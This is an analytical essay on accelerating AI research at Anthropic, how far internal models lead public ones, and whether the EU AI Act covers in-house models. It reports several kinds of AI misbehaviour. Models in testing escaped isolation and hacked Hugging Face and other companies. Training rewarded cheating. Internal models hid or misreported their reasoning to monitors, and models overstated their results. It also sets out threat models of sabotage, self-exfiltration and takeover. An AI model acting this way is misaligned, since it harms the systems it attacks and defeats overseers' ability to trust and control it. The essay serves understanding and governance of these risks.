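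Some bottlenecks are harder to remove through reorganisation. METR's July note lists several that could end an acceleration early, including shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training and running models. METR did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and it could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The dispute over Anthropic's productivity figures

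Anthropic reports that its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In *When AI builds itself*, the company calls this number "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It still regards the figure as evidence of acceleration, since it does not reward employees for writing more lines. Staff therefore have little reason to pad their code, but a model can write longer code than a person would have.

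Anthropic has also reported a productivity uplift of about four times from Mythos Preview, and said it took the figure seriously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if the claim were true, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up its AI tools in exchange for each technical employee getting four hours of work done in every hour, including thinking, reading and meetings. Redwood Research calls this a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" and thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models provided one. A person can honestly report finishing a task in a quarter of the time without meeting this standard, because people tend to give models the tasks that models do well.

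By October, self-reported speedups had grown. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions and reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even accurate answers would only show how quickly people work, and a company's rate of progress also depends on chips and the quality of its ideas. This is the reason for trying to measure the models' progress directly.

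### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

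METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

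The evidence that outsiders can inspect uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can track progress even as individual tests go out of date. METR found that Anthropic's progress on AECI was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's analytical choices, such as how it assumed task difficulty to be distributed. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Models are also nearing the maximum score on the benchmarks, which leaves little room to show improvement.

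The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case other companies' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. The published data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. On the benchmark evidence alone, 1.4 is a reasonable estimate of the acceleration.

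METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase by October 2026, a figure it called substantially uncertain. If the pace had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its original level.

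Hiring is the main publicly known alternative to AI as an explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, reports that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic blacked out, except to say it was a "non-AI factor". Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

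Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". They covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

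How far to trust that judgement depends partly on METR, which had unusual access and kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work, and that METR could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. None of this suggests that the judgement on acceleration is wrong, but the 80% figure rests almost entirely on evidence that Anthropic showed METR and would not let it publish, so outsiders have much less reason to rely on it than on the 1.9 figure.

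### What the estimate looks like without unreleased models

METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This let it chart models that never went on sale alongside those that did, and the added points affect the result considerably.

Suppose a hypothetical company's best score rises by 15 points a year until October 2025, then by 29 points over the next year. Progress may have nearly doubled in speed, or one unusually good model may have added 14 points at once while other progress continued at 15 points a year. If progress sped up, later models would keep improving at the new rate, whereas after a one-time jump they would improve at the old one. Distinguishing the two therefore requires scores from later models, some of which are unreleased if the company holds models back.

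Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support the view that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the underlying pace never changed. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including the most recent ones raised the estimate to about 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. METR also found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump.

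When the commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart, a compromise between the two explanations matched the data quite well. It had a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new model took ten weeks to affect research. The commenter guessed that the pace had reached about twice the old rate by the autumn but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, which dprkay takes to mean that they are other checkpoints of the same pretrained model. If so, they add less new information than two separately pretrained models would.

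Someone who follows only product launches would see the weakest evidence. An outsider's estimate differs from METR's largely because the outsider did not know some of the models existed.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for accelerated research progress. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the company will treat progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more compute or other inputs.

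METR had been reviewing Anthropic's statements on this subject since the spring. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

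METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research, but had not considered that research might speed up substantially well before that point. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research, suggested that the model could not do so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see.

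By August the question had moved from full automation to speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the same report was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under two times, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

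METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, wrote the next day that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

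The dispute over 1.97 is partly about a round number, the policy's threshold of two. METR's interval for AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no current measurement could distinguish a company at 1.9 from one at 2.1. A company that waits for clear proof that it has passed two will find out late. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

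Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger gain for the people doing the research. Capability improves through more training compute and better methods, whose effects multiply, so their growth rates add. If methods account for half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods account for two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of two to three.

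Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, using a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas, in which progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute for experiments. With the same number of chips, labour has to rise fourfold to double progress and ninefold to triple it. She then allows for the easy ideas running out faster as research speeds up, and arrives at a labour gain of very roughly tenfold, close to the 12 times that staff reported in their Slack polls.

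The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends on the assumption about bottlenecks. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, more labour always helps, even with a fixed supply of chips, whereas in the bottleneck formula, time spent waiting for experiments limits the speedup. If half of research time is people's own work, which AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half is waiting for experiments, the bottleneck formula gives a speedup of 1.85 in finding methods and Cobb–Douglas gives about 3.5. If methods supply half of overall growth, total progress is 1.4 times as fast under the bottleneck formula and 2.2 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas. METR's uncertainty range, from 1.3 to 3, includes both.

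The two formulas also give different forecasts. If labour can substitute for chips, each better model speeds up research more, and the gains compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this kind would reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details of its analysis of bottlenecks. The formulas leave out practical limits. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, spending on agents by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between July 10 and August 15, to $7,500 a day, and it cannot keep doubling for long. RL may also already use too much of the training compute for its share to double again.

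### When models do the research alone

Models have performed much less impressively in tests where they work by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. Each model ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The models also overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

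Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Both sets of findings can be true because METR measured a company whose staff use models, while the other two studies tested models working alone. In the invented ten-day project, a model might do nearly all of the coding and still be useless for the two days spent deciding what to try. The project would finish much sooner, but the same model would fail if asked to do all of it. Kirgis and colleagues found this split in a single experiment, where the engineering succeeded and the research did not. The failures also fit METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

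Human review also reduces the harm from models' mistakes. A model that overstates its results is a serious problem if nobody checks them, but an experienced researcher at Anthropic can read the write-up, notice that the gain disappears on a second run, and drop the idea after an afternoon. Ten quick experiments with one success may still be more useful than one careful experiment that takes a week, as long as someone can tell which one succeeded.

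The tests alone are weak evidence, since Epoch AI's covered only one method and the other covered only two questions. Epoch AI's budget of thousands of dollars is about what OpenAI's heaviest users were spending in a day. By October, Anthropic's staff also had unreleased models stronger than Fable 5, the model Epoch AI tested. These differences would make the models look weaker outside the company than they are inside it, but correcting for them probably wouldn't raise the 2% enough to match the human method.

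A model that invents so little could still double the pace of research if most progress is incremental. Anthropic argues that paradigm shifts such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress between them is incremental work of the kind Claude does well. METR's evidence is consistent with that, but AECI is also made up of well-specified tasks, the kind on which RL improves models most readily. Anthropic could be doubling its pace on those tasks while models' skill at choosing research directions improves much more slowly. Then the faster progress would only partly feed back into research, and people's judgement would still limit the loop.

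If a model matched the human method in Epoch AI's test without having seen it, the share of research that only people can do would have started to shrink, loosening the limit in the bottleneck formula. The newest models already knew of the method, so repeating the test properly would require a method that was published after their training data ends or never published.

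## How far internal models run ahead, and what can go wrong before release

The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best released model on the same date. A developer could calculate it on any day, but none of the leading companies appears to publish it. Outsiders have to rely on a few published results, what employees tell reporters, and METR's chart of Anthropic's progress, which shows unreleased models next to released ones and so gives a rough idea of how far ahead the company's in-house models are.

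### A gap of about five points

Brinton's essay *If it's not safe for the public* (November 24, 2026) uses the chart to estimate Anthropic's gap day by day. The estimates run from late February, when most staff could first use an early Mythos Preview, to late September, when a model that outsiders know only as Model 4 arrived. The gap averaged about 5 points on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

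An invented example shows how such an average works. Staff get a model that scores 160 while the best public model scores 154. Sixty days later, the company releases one that scores 158. Thirty days after that, staff get one that scores 163, and the measurement ends after another thirty days. The gap is 6 points for the first sixty days, 2 for the next thirty and 5 for the last thirty, which averages 4.75 over the 120 days. The gap on any given day could be much wider or narrower than the average.

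Brinton's figure depends on which models count as available. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, but on June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The average gap rose to 5.4 when Brinton allowed for Fable's absence, and fell to 4.5 under another set of assumptions.

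The scores are uncertain too. On the original index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That interval is about 7 points wide, which is more than the gap Brinton found. Averaging over seven months reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem to, because the same few models supply the scores every day. If the index overrates Mythos Preview by 3 points, the gap is 3 points too large on every day that Mythos Preview is the best internal model. Errors that affect all of Anthropic's models equally matter less, because they cancel out when one score is subtracted from another.

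Other choices affect the estimate in different directions. METR dated each internal model by the day most employees could use it, so a model used by only one research team would not count yet, and the true gap could be larger. Brinton began counting just after an unusually strong model arrived. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's best model was probably Opus 4.6, which was on sale, so a longer window would probably give a lower average. He also compared internal models with those available to the public. Under the broader definition of release used here, Mythos Preview counts as released once outside partners had it in April, which would shrink the gap from then on.

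A five-point lead is easier to interpret when converted into time. If Anthropic's best score used to rise 15 points a year, a round number chosen only for illustration, five points took four months. METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which would cut that to about two months. This modest lead roughly matches the company's dates. Mythos Preview reached partners six weeks after most staff had it, and the public got Fable 5, the first widely available model of that class, after fifteen weeks.

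### What a three-month lag hides

A fixed delay before release hides more progress when progress is faster. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, a three-month delay hides as much progress as 3 × 1.9 = 5.7 months did at the earlier pace. Across METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the figure ranges from 4.5 to 8.4 months. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, gives 4.2 months. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a company would have to release its models within about seven weeks to hide only as much progress as a three-month delay once did.

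The calculation treats progress as smooth, although new models arrive in jumps. Just before a release, the public may be a whole generation behind. In March 2026, anyone judging the threat to their software by the best model on sale would have looked at Opus 4.6, which rarely turned a known Firefox flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic's staff already had an early version of Mythos Preview, the model that would do so routinely. The two models were only a few points apart on a general index, despite the large difference in this skill.

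### Results from models outsiders cannot use

Companies sometimes announce what a model has achieved before anyone outside can use it. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that he used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Two weeks later, in six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every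 step.

Both results show that the companies had unreleased models able to do this kind of work on those dates. They don't show how far ahead of released models these were. Measuring that would require giving the best released model the same guidance, computing budget and number of attempts. By his own account, Alpöge steered the approach until close to the end, and a mathematician of his ability might have got a long way with a public model. Computers can also check answers in mathematics, and reinforcement learning (RL) is likely to put internal models furthest ahead in fields like this. A developer's lead in giving legal advice or planning a research programme could be much smaller.

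Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. This is weaker evidence than a score, because "far" is vague and the sources were anonymous. But Mills's report appeared two months after Brinton's window closed, and the gap may have widened since. If so, Brinton's 5 points were about right for the summer but are too low now.

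### Why companies hold models back

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A company may build such a model to test a training method, then use what it learned in a model it sells.

Before selling a model, a developer first has to make it safe, by training it to refuse dangerous requests and building classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds more routine work, such as user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal review and publicity. Customers also want skills that researchers don't need, such as designing slides, and these take extra training. None of this is necessary for a model that will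 only write training code for its developer.

That work can take longer than the company hoped. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in the spring, and on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Some people Mills interviewed doubt that any filter would be enough for the strongest models, and staff at both companies have debated keeping future models in-house permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

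Limited computing capacity can also give companies a reason to keep a model internal. Chips that are answering customers' questions can't run experiments at the same time, and the largest models need the most chips per answer. When OpenAI's researchers each spend hundreds of dollars a day on agents, they use hardware that could otherwise serve customers. A developer may earn more by using a very large model as a research assistant, or to train smaller and cheaper models, than by selling access to it.

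Competition also gives companies a reason to delay release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a company with sole access to a model that speeds up research has a strong reason to guard it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay in the AI forecasting newsletter AI Futures Notes, describes two ways that release gives this advantage away. Rivals can use the model to automate their own research. They can also collect its answers and train their own models to imitate them, a technique called distillation, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic has begun to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research, which may reduce both problems.

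Governments can also delay releases. Besides the export controls on Fable 5, the US government restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to AI Futures Notes. Patel thinks models that can do some office jobs from start to finish are a year or two away. If each release puts another group of people out of work, he expects executives to fear a political reaction that they could avoid by keeping the model in-house.

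### Whether the gap will widen

Patel expects the gap to grow for two reasons. First, as the arithmetic above shows, the same number of weeks covers more progress as research accelerates. Second, the delay before release gets longer. As models become more capable, the safeguards needed for release become harder to build, and the staff who build them are not working on the next model. Companies also have less reason to release, because a company that believes it is close to superintelligence expects to earn far more by getting there first than by selling today's models for a few more months. Patel concludes that the leading companies may stop releasing anything close to what they use themselves.

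The arithmetic is hard to dispute if METR's estimate of the acceleration is roughly right. The claim about incentives assumes that a company can afford to wait. Companies pay for chips with revenue and investors' money, and investors look at revenue. Anthropic is now listed on the Nasdaq, so investors would easily notice a year without a better product. Customers can also switch suppliers, so when two companies are close, one that holds back its best model loses business to the other. This pressure disappears only when one company has a long lead. OpenAI delayed its model Astra after the July incident at Hugging Face but still released it in early September.

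A company could escape some of that pressure by selling a series of cheaper models distilled from its strongest model, which it would never release. The products would keep improving and customers would be content. Competition would then limit how outdated the public models became but do little to close the gap between them and the internal model.

The dates so far do not settle the matter. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, longer than the fifteen weeks between most of Anthropic's staff getting Mythos Preview and the public getting Fable 5. But progress was slower then. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, so GPT-4's six months covered about as much progress as three months in 2024 or 2025. On the same scale, fifteen weeks at METR's 1.9 times comes to about six and a half months. These conversions are rough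 because they mix two indexes and two sets of models. They suggest that the calendar gap shrank while the amount of progress within it about doubled, which supports the first half of Patel's argument but not the second.

For now, Anthropic's pause on general release suggests a wider gap between internal and public models, since its staff can keep using new models while the public waits. A pause of a few weeks will hardly matter, but if each new generation of models needs a longer one, both parts of Patel's claim will have been right.

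### The harms that do not need a release

A gap is not harmful in itself. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, so they had time to fix flaws before attackers had an equally strong model. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. The worry is what can happen inside the company in the meantime.

Theft is the clearest example of what can go wrong before release. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any of the developer's safeguards, and AI Frontiers expects foreign governments to be among the thieves. METR noted in a January 2025 essay that a company can end the risk from customers by shutting off public access, and the risk from staff by stopping internal use, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the company keeps them. The danger therefore begins when training produces a model worth stealing,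 and testing just before release does almost nothing about it. METR concedes that secrecy offers some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have not heard of. But secrecy also leaves defenders unprepared, because a hospital or a power company cannot plan for an attack by a model whose abilities only its developer knows.

Employees would not have to steal an internal model to misuse it. METR warned that they might do so for ideological or practical reasons, though it cited no actual case. They may have access to versions that comply with any request, like the "helpful-only" Mythos Preview that Anthropic kept for testing. METR's example was an image generator without filters, which can make fake photographs that people cannot tell from real ones. If only the company knows that such a tool exists, the public has less reason to be suspicious of photographs and may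 believe the fakes.

The ease of misuse depends on the safeguards inside the company, which are often weaker than the public ones. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a September briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank. Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and often run with cybersecurity safeguards off. He also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release do not reflect how they have actually used the model. He based this on recent incidents and pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face. He called missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some of these incidents, without naming which. Chan has co-written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so he is closer to the companies than most critics.

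The third harm is loss of control through automated research, which depends on models doing much more of the work than they do now. A model that has picked up an aim its developers did not intend could pass it on if its job is to build its successor. METR's list of things such a model might attempt includes sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company and winning human supporters. Patel adds that it could tamper with the data used to train later models or leave hidden weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them. AI Futures Notes argues that the critical moment would therefore come before release. The visible catastrophe might come later, when a far more capable successor is running everywhere, but by then the earlier model would already have shaped the successor's aims during work that nobody outside the company saw.

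A model could also leave defects in its successors without any hidden aim, by being careless or overstating its results, and AI Frontiers lists unreliability alongside sabotage. The full scenario is unlikely for now because people still review the models' work and models depend on people for the most important parts of training. But the safeguard researchers have relied on most, reading a model's written reasoning, is getting weaker. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them.

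The last harm is a concentration of power, which the people involved might not regard as harmful. Stix and colleagues warned in a 2025 report for Apollo Research that a company whose models automate research could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing, and could eventually become strong enough to escape democratic checks. Competitors and legislators would judge the company by its products, which would look ordinary. AI Futures Notes treats this scenario as similar to a takeover by a misaligned model. The main difference is that the model would be carrying out the wishes of one person or a small group.

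A company could gain unusual power over everyone else only with a very large lead, and two months would not be enough. The size of the gap matters more for this harm than for the others. A thief, for example, needs only one good model, whatever the public has. A wide gap also leaves outsiders without the experience they would need to recognise the problem. METR argued in 2025 that the public has a right to know what is coming so that it can give its views or prepare.

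### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to attack either. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

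The case supports the argument for earlier duties. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty triggered by release would never have applied to it. OpenAI's own checks did not make up for that, since the company connected the attack to its models only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model's predecessors for cheating in ways that resembled its later behaviour. RL can reinforce such behaviour long before a release.

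The break-in happened during testing, so a rule that began with internal use would not have covered it either. A duty tied to the model itself might have, if the research model was over the threshold. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. In its 2025 essay, METR asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, but such tests are a risk if the company does not isolate them properly. Gioino reported that, according to Anthropic, its models hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring used on public versions. Axios adds that Meta has disclosed a similar case.

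GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable to Sol in scale, so the incident is poor evidence that internal models are far ahead of public ones. It is better evidence that the same kind of model behaves differently with weaker safeguards, and that weaker safeguards are more common in-house. The risk in July came at least as much from how OpenAI ran the models as from how capable they were.

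### How dangerous today's internal models are

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue aims of their own, was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave.

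METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring, even though the overall verdict was the same.

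METR judged the risk to be low because the models Anthropic had in July were limited in ability. That reason weakens with every improvement in capability, so the assessment has to be repeated for each new model, and at the current pace internal models improve about as much in two months as they used to in four. If METR had found the risk low because the safeguards were good, the finding might have carried over to the next model, or at least given Anthropic something to extend.

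## Which current rules reach a model used only in-house

METR could assess Anthropic's internal models this year because Anthropic agreed to it. Whether a less willing company would have to disclose a model it uses only in-house depends on where it operates, and often on the wording of a definition. California already requires some disclosure, and New York will from January 1, 2027. In the European Union, whether the AI Act requires disclosure is disputed. At the US federal level, there is only a bill and a voluntary framework.

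### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model is a set of trained weights that can do many kinds of task. Adding the software, tools and permissions that let people use it turns it into a system. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to any provider, European or foreign, that places a system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU. For models, it mentions only placing on the market. The Act therefore does not appear to cover a company that lets its own staff use a model without turning it into a system.

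This matters because a frontier developer's heaviest duties under the Act concern the model itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. Under Article 52, the provider must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. This deadline depends on training compute rather than release, but it applies only to companies within the Act's scope.

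Both sides of the argument about scope rely on Recital 97. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but not to override them. Under Recital 97, the duties for models begin when the provider places the model on the market, and they do not cover a model used before then only for research, development or prototyping. If the provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. But the duties do not apply to a company's own model that it uses for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

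### Four readings that bring internal use into scope

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum written at Apollo Research, identifies four phrases in Article 2(1) that could cover a system used only by its developer. Pistillo thinks that these phrases, together with the rest of the Act, make coverage the more plausible interpretation, but he calls the question open.

The EU AI Act reaches in-house use most directly through the term "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines as supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an in-house coding agent to its engineers in Dublin seems to fit this definition exactly. But nobody has yet interpreted "in the Union" for this purpose, so a developer could keep the agent away from its European staff and argue that it had put nothing into service there.

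Pistillo also considers whether internal use could be a form of "placing on the market". Article 3(10) requires a supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act does not define commercial activity, so he draws on definitions from other EU sources. The Commission's guide to product law describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 regulation on traded goods extends it to use in the trader's own business. On that meaning, an engineer using a model at work counts as commercial activity. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support treating internal use as placing on the market, because their examples include a model used for "internal processes".

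Pistillo himself doubts this reading. It stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats as separate events. The guidelines give the reading only limited support because they do not bind courts and, if they are consistent with Recital 97, their example can cover only the internal processes that the recital does not exempt.

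The Act could also apply to the user of an in-house model. Article 2(1)(b) covers "deployers" located in the Union, and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition doesn't require the system to come from another company, so a developer's European office could be the deployer of its parent's unreleased system. But deployers have duties mainly when a system falls into one of the Act's high-risk uses, such as hiring, and writing training code isn't one of them. The duties on systemic risk fall on providers.

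The last phrase covers companies outside Europe whose system's output "is used in the Union". In Pistillo's example, a foreign developer runs a research agent only abroad but shares its findings with staff in Europe, who act on them. This reading would prevent companies from avoiding the law by keeping the system out of Dublin. However, a single emailed result could then bring a Californian system under EU law, which seems inconsistent with the carefully limited geographic scope of the neighbouring provisions. A court might well require a closer link to the EU.

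Apart from the market reading, all of this concerns systems. To argue that the duties for models also apply, Pistillo relies on the part of Recital 97 about integration. A model is of little use for research until somebody connects it to code, tools and computing power, which makes a system. Once staff start using that system, he argues, the model inside counts as placed on the market. He adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's strongest model. He acknowledges that the drafters may have intended lighter rules for general-purpose models than for systems.

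I think the integration argument is the best of these, but it works only if the recital's exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply. Pistillo mentions that exception only in a footnote.

The outcome probably depends on the word "essential". Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, so it is hard to call that work inessential to Anthropic's products. A company could reply that it built and sold models without such help before and could do so again. An unreleased model that only tests ideas for a later generation is an even harder case, because the product it contributes to may be a year away.

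### The research exemptions

Two exemptions could exclude a research model from the Act even if one of Pistillo's readings is right. One, Article 2(6), covers systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A general assistant that engineers, lawyers and recruiters all use has more than one purpose, so it does not qualify. A model that a company trained only to do AI research comes closer to qualifying, but the Act does not define scientific research.

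Pistillo uses Recital 25 to distinguish scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the recital treats separately and leaves within the Act once the system is in service. He bases the distinction on the EU's chemicals regulation, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, deliberately training a small model to misbehave in order to study it would be scientific research, as would building a model to help researchers understand how networks compute. Work on RL pipelines or on getting more out of each chip would be product-oriented, and developers want research agents mostly for this kind of work.

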